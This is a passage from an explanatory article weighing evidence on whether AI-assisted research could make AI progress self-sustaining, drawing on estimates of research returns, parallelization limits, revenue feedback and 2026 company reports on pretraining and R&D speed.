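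Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would be only 4.4% a point. Even if people did become four times as productive, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because experiments still need computing power. If human work had a weight of one-third in that total, a fourfold gain would come to about 3% a point.

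The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold. If tenfold is right and research effort tripled, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If the rate is 2.5-fold, an estimate for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown much more than threefold in 2026, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

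The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and the help was probably greater at the most recent points than at the early ones. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback was getting stronger. The first part is fragile because the threshold depends heavily on one uncertain growth rate.

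They also point out that the loop could work for some abilities and not others. AI might rapidly get better at making algorithms faster, where a computer can check the result, without getting better at work that is hard to grade. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. AI may therefore cause a burst of progress that stops when such gains run out.

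Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more favourable estimate. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Both have to improve fast enough for a software-only acceleration. If AI can do only some tasks, progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If it can do nearly all of them but inefficiently, the fixed stock of chips has to cover too much work. In his simulations, which draw on the uncertainty in the data, a software-only acceleration happens 49% of the time. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

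The tasks in his model are complements (σ = 0.61), but progress can still accelerate because the share of tasks that needs people keeps shrinking. The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power for experiments, which is the limit that Davidson and his critics disagree about. It therefore shows only how likely AI thinking is to replace human thinking fast enough for progress to accelerate.

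### Revenue that buys more computers

All these calculations hold hardware fixed, but better AI also brings in money for chips. A company that sells a more capable model can spend the revenue on larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers, which lead to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop's strength adds to that of the software loop. By their figures, the software loop's strength is about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%). If revenue added more than 0.4, AI progress could sustain its own acceleration even though better algorithms alone could not.

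Nobody has measured how much revenue adds. AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year, but investors pay for much of their computing, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what customers buy. Cunningham and colleagues treat the revenue loop as slower than the software loop. The revenue loop also needs chip factories, power stations and sites for data centres, so it is not a software-only acceleration. Opposition from Americans led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

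With the revenue loop, progress could accelerate even if σ is low. If thinking and computing power are strong complements, a shortage of chips stops a software-only acceleration, but it also makes each extra chip more valuable, so companies have more reason to buy them. Progress would then accelerate only as fast as industry could supply the hardware, and capital, materials and demand would limit that supply as they do for any other product.

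### Work that more researchers can't share

More chips don't necessarily make it possible to use more researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

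Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. Training an AI model also involves some calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. If a research project needs 20 two-week experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes 40 weeks whether the company has a thousand chips or a million. More chips would let the company run many such projects at once, but finishing any one of them sooner would require faster chips, shorter experiments or a way to skip steps.

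Large numbers of AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. This could bring a large gain, but only once. After that, further progress depends on how quickly coordination improves:

- If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual calculations still hold.
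- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A company could have plenty of both thinking and computing power and still have to wait, so Trammell's limit is different from a shortage of either. He thinks that in the past a lack of researchers and equipment usually mattered more, so this limit may be hard to see in historical data. It applies mainly to the gains from adding researchers. But smarter AI researchers might choose a path that needs 10 experiments in a row where people would need 20.

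He suggests testing the limit by giving growing teams of AI agents a task such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR has run a related test, varying how much an agent could spend on that task in one run. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's budget covered experiments as well as thinking, so a lack of chips doesn't explain why its progress levelled off. It seems to have run out of good ideas, which suggests that the quality of thinking was the limit. But this was a single run, and later models may do better.

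### What sped up in 2026

By late 2026 the companies had begun to publish evidence about the pace of their own research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

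By the company's own account, then, computing power explains more of this gain than AI's thinking does. The steady rate of progress is weaker evidence, because progress at Google DeepMind might have slowed without AI's help. Moore's Law also stayed steady while engineers got much better design software.

In an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Such help can be a major factor without accelerating progress, so the interview doesn't contradict the October report. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent work in mind. But the report deserves more weight,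 because his published remarks include no measurement of the effect and a company's chief has reasons to describe its progress favourably.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Over the same few months that reasoning models appeared, companies also gave models more computing power to answer each question and did more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reasoning models were a new idea, but they improved results by using more computing power, so thinking and computing power look like complements here.

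On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI measured it on its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Under the usual relationship between loss and computing power, the decline would have slowed.

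Extra hardware alone can't plausibly explain this. Each tripling of effective computing (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) usually lowers the loss by about as much as the previous tripling, or less. Even if effective computing grew only threefold a year before 2026, it would have to grow by 3⁷, or about 2,200-fold, a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast. Training computing has grown only four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Most of the change must therefore have come from better algorithms, better training data or both. This change is the best evidence in the 2026 record for thinking as the main cause.

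It is less clear whether people or AI did the thinking. The faster decline began at about the time OpenAI greatly expanded its use of coding agents, which is consistent with a large contribution from AI. But the company's researchers may have had a few very good ideas themselves, and they needed chips to test the ideas in either case. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it didn't think this had already started.

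A model can also get much better at predicting one company's code without improving as much elsewhere, for instance if its training data includes more code of that kind. Google DeepMind's index covers capability more broadly, and it stayed on trend until the new model. Both records can be accurate, because they come from different companies and measure different things. OpenAI may have found much better ways to train models in 2026 while Google DeepMind's progress still depended mainly on adding computing power.
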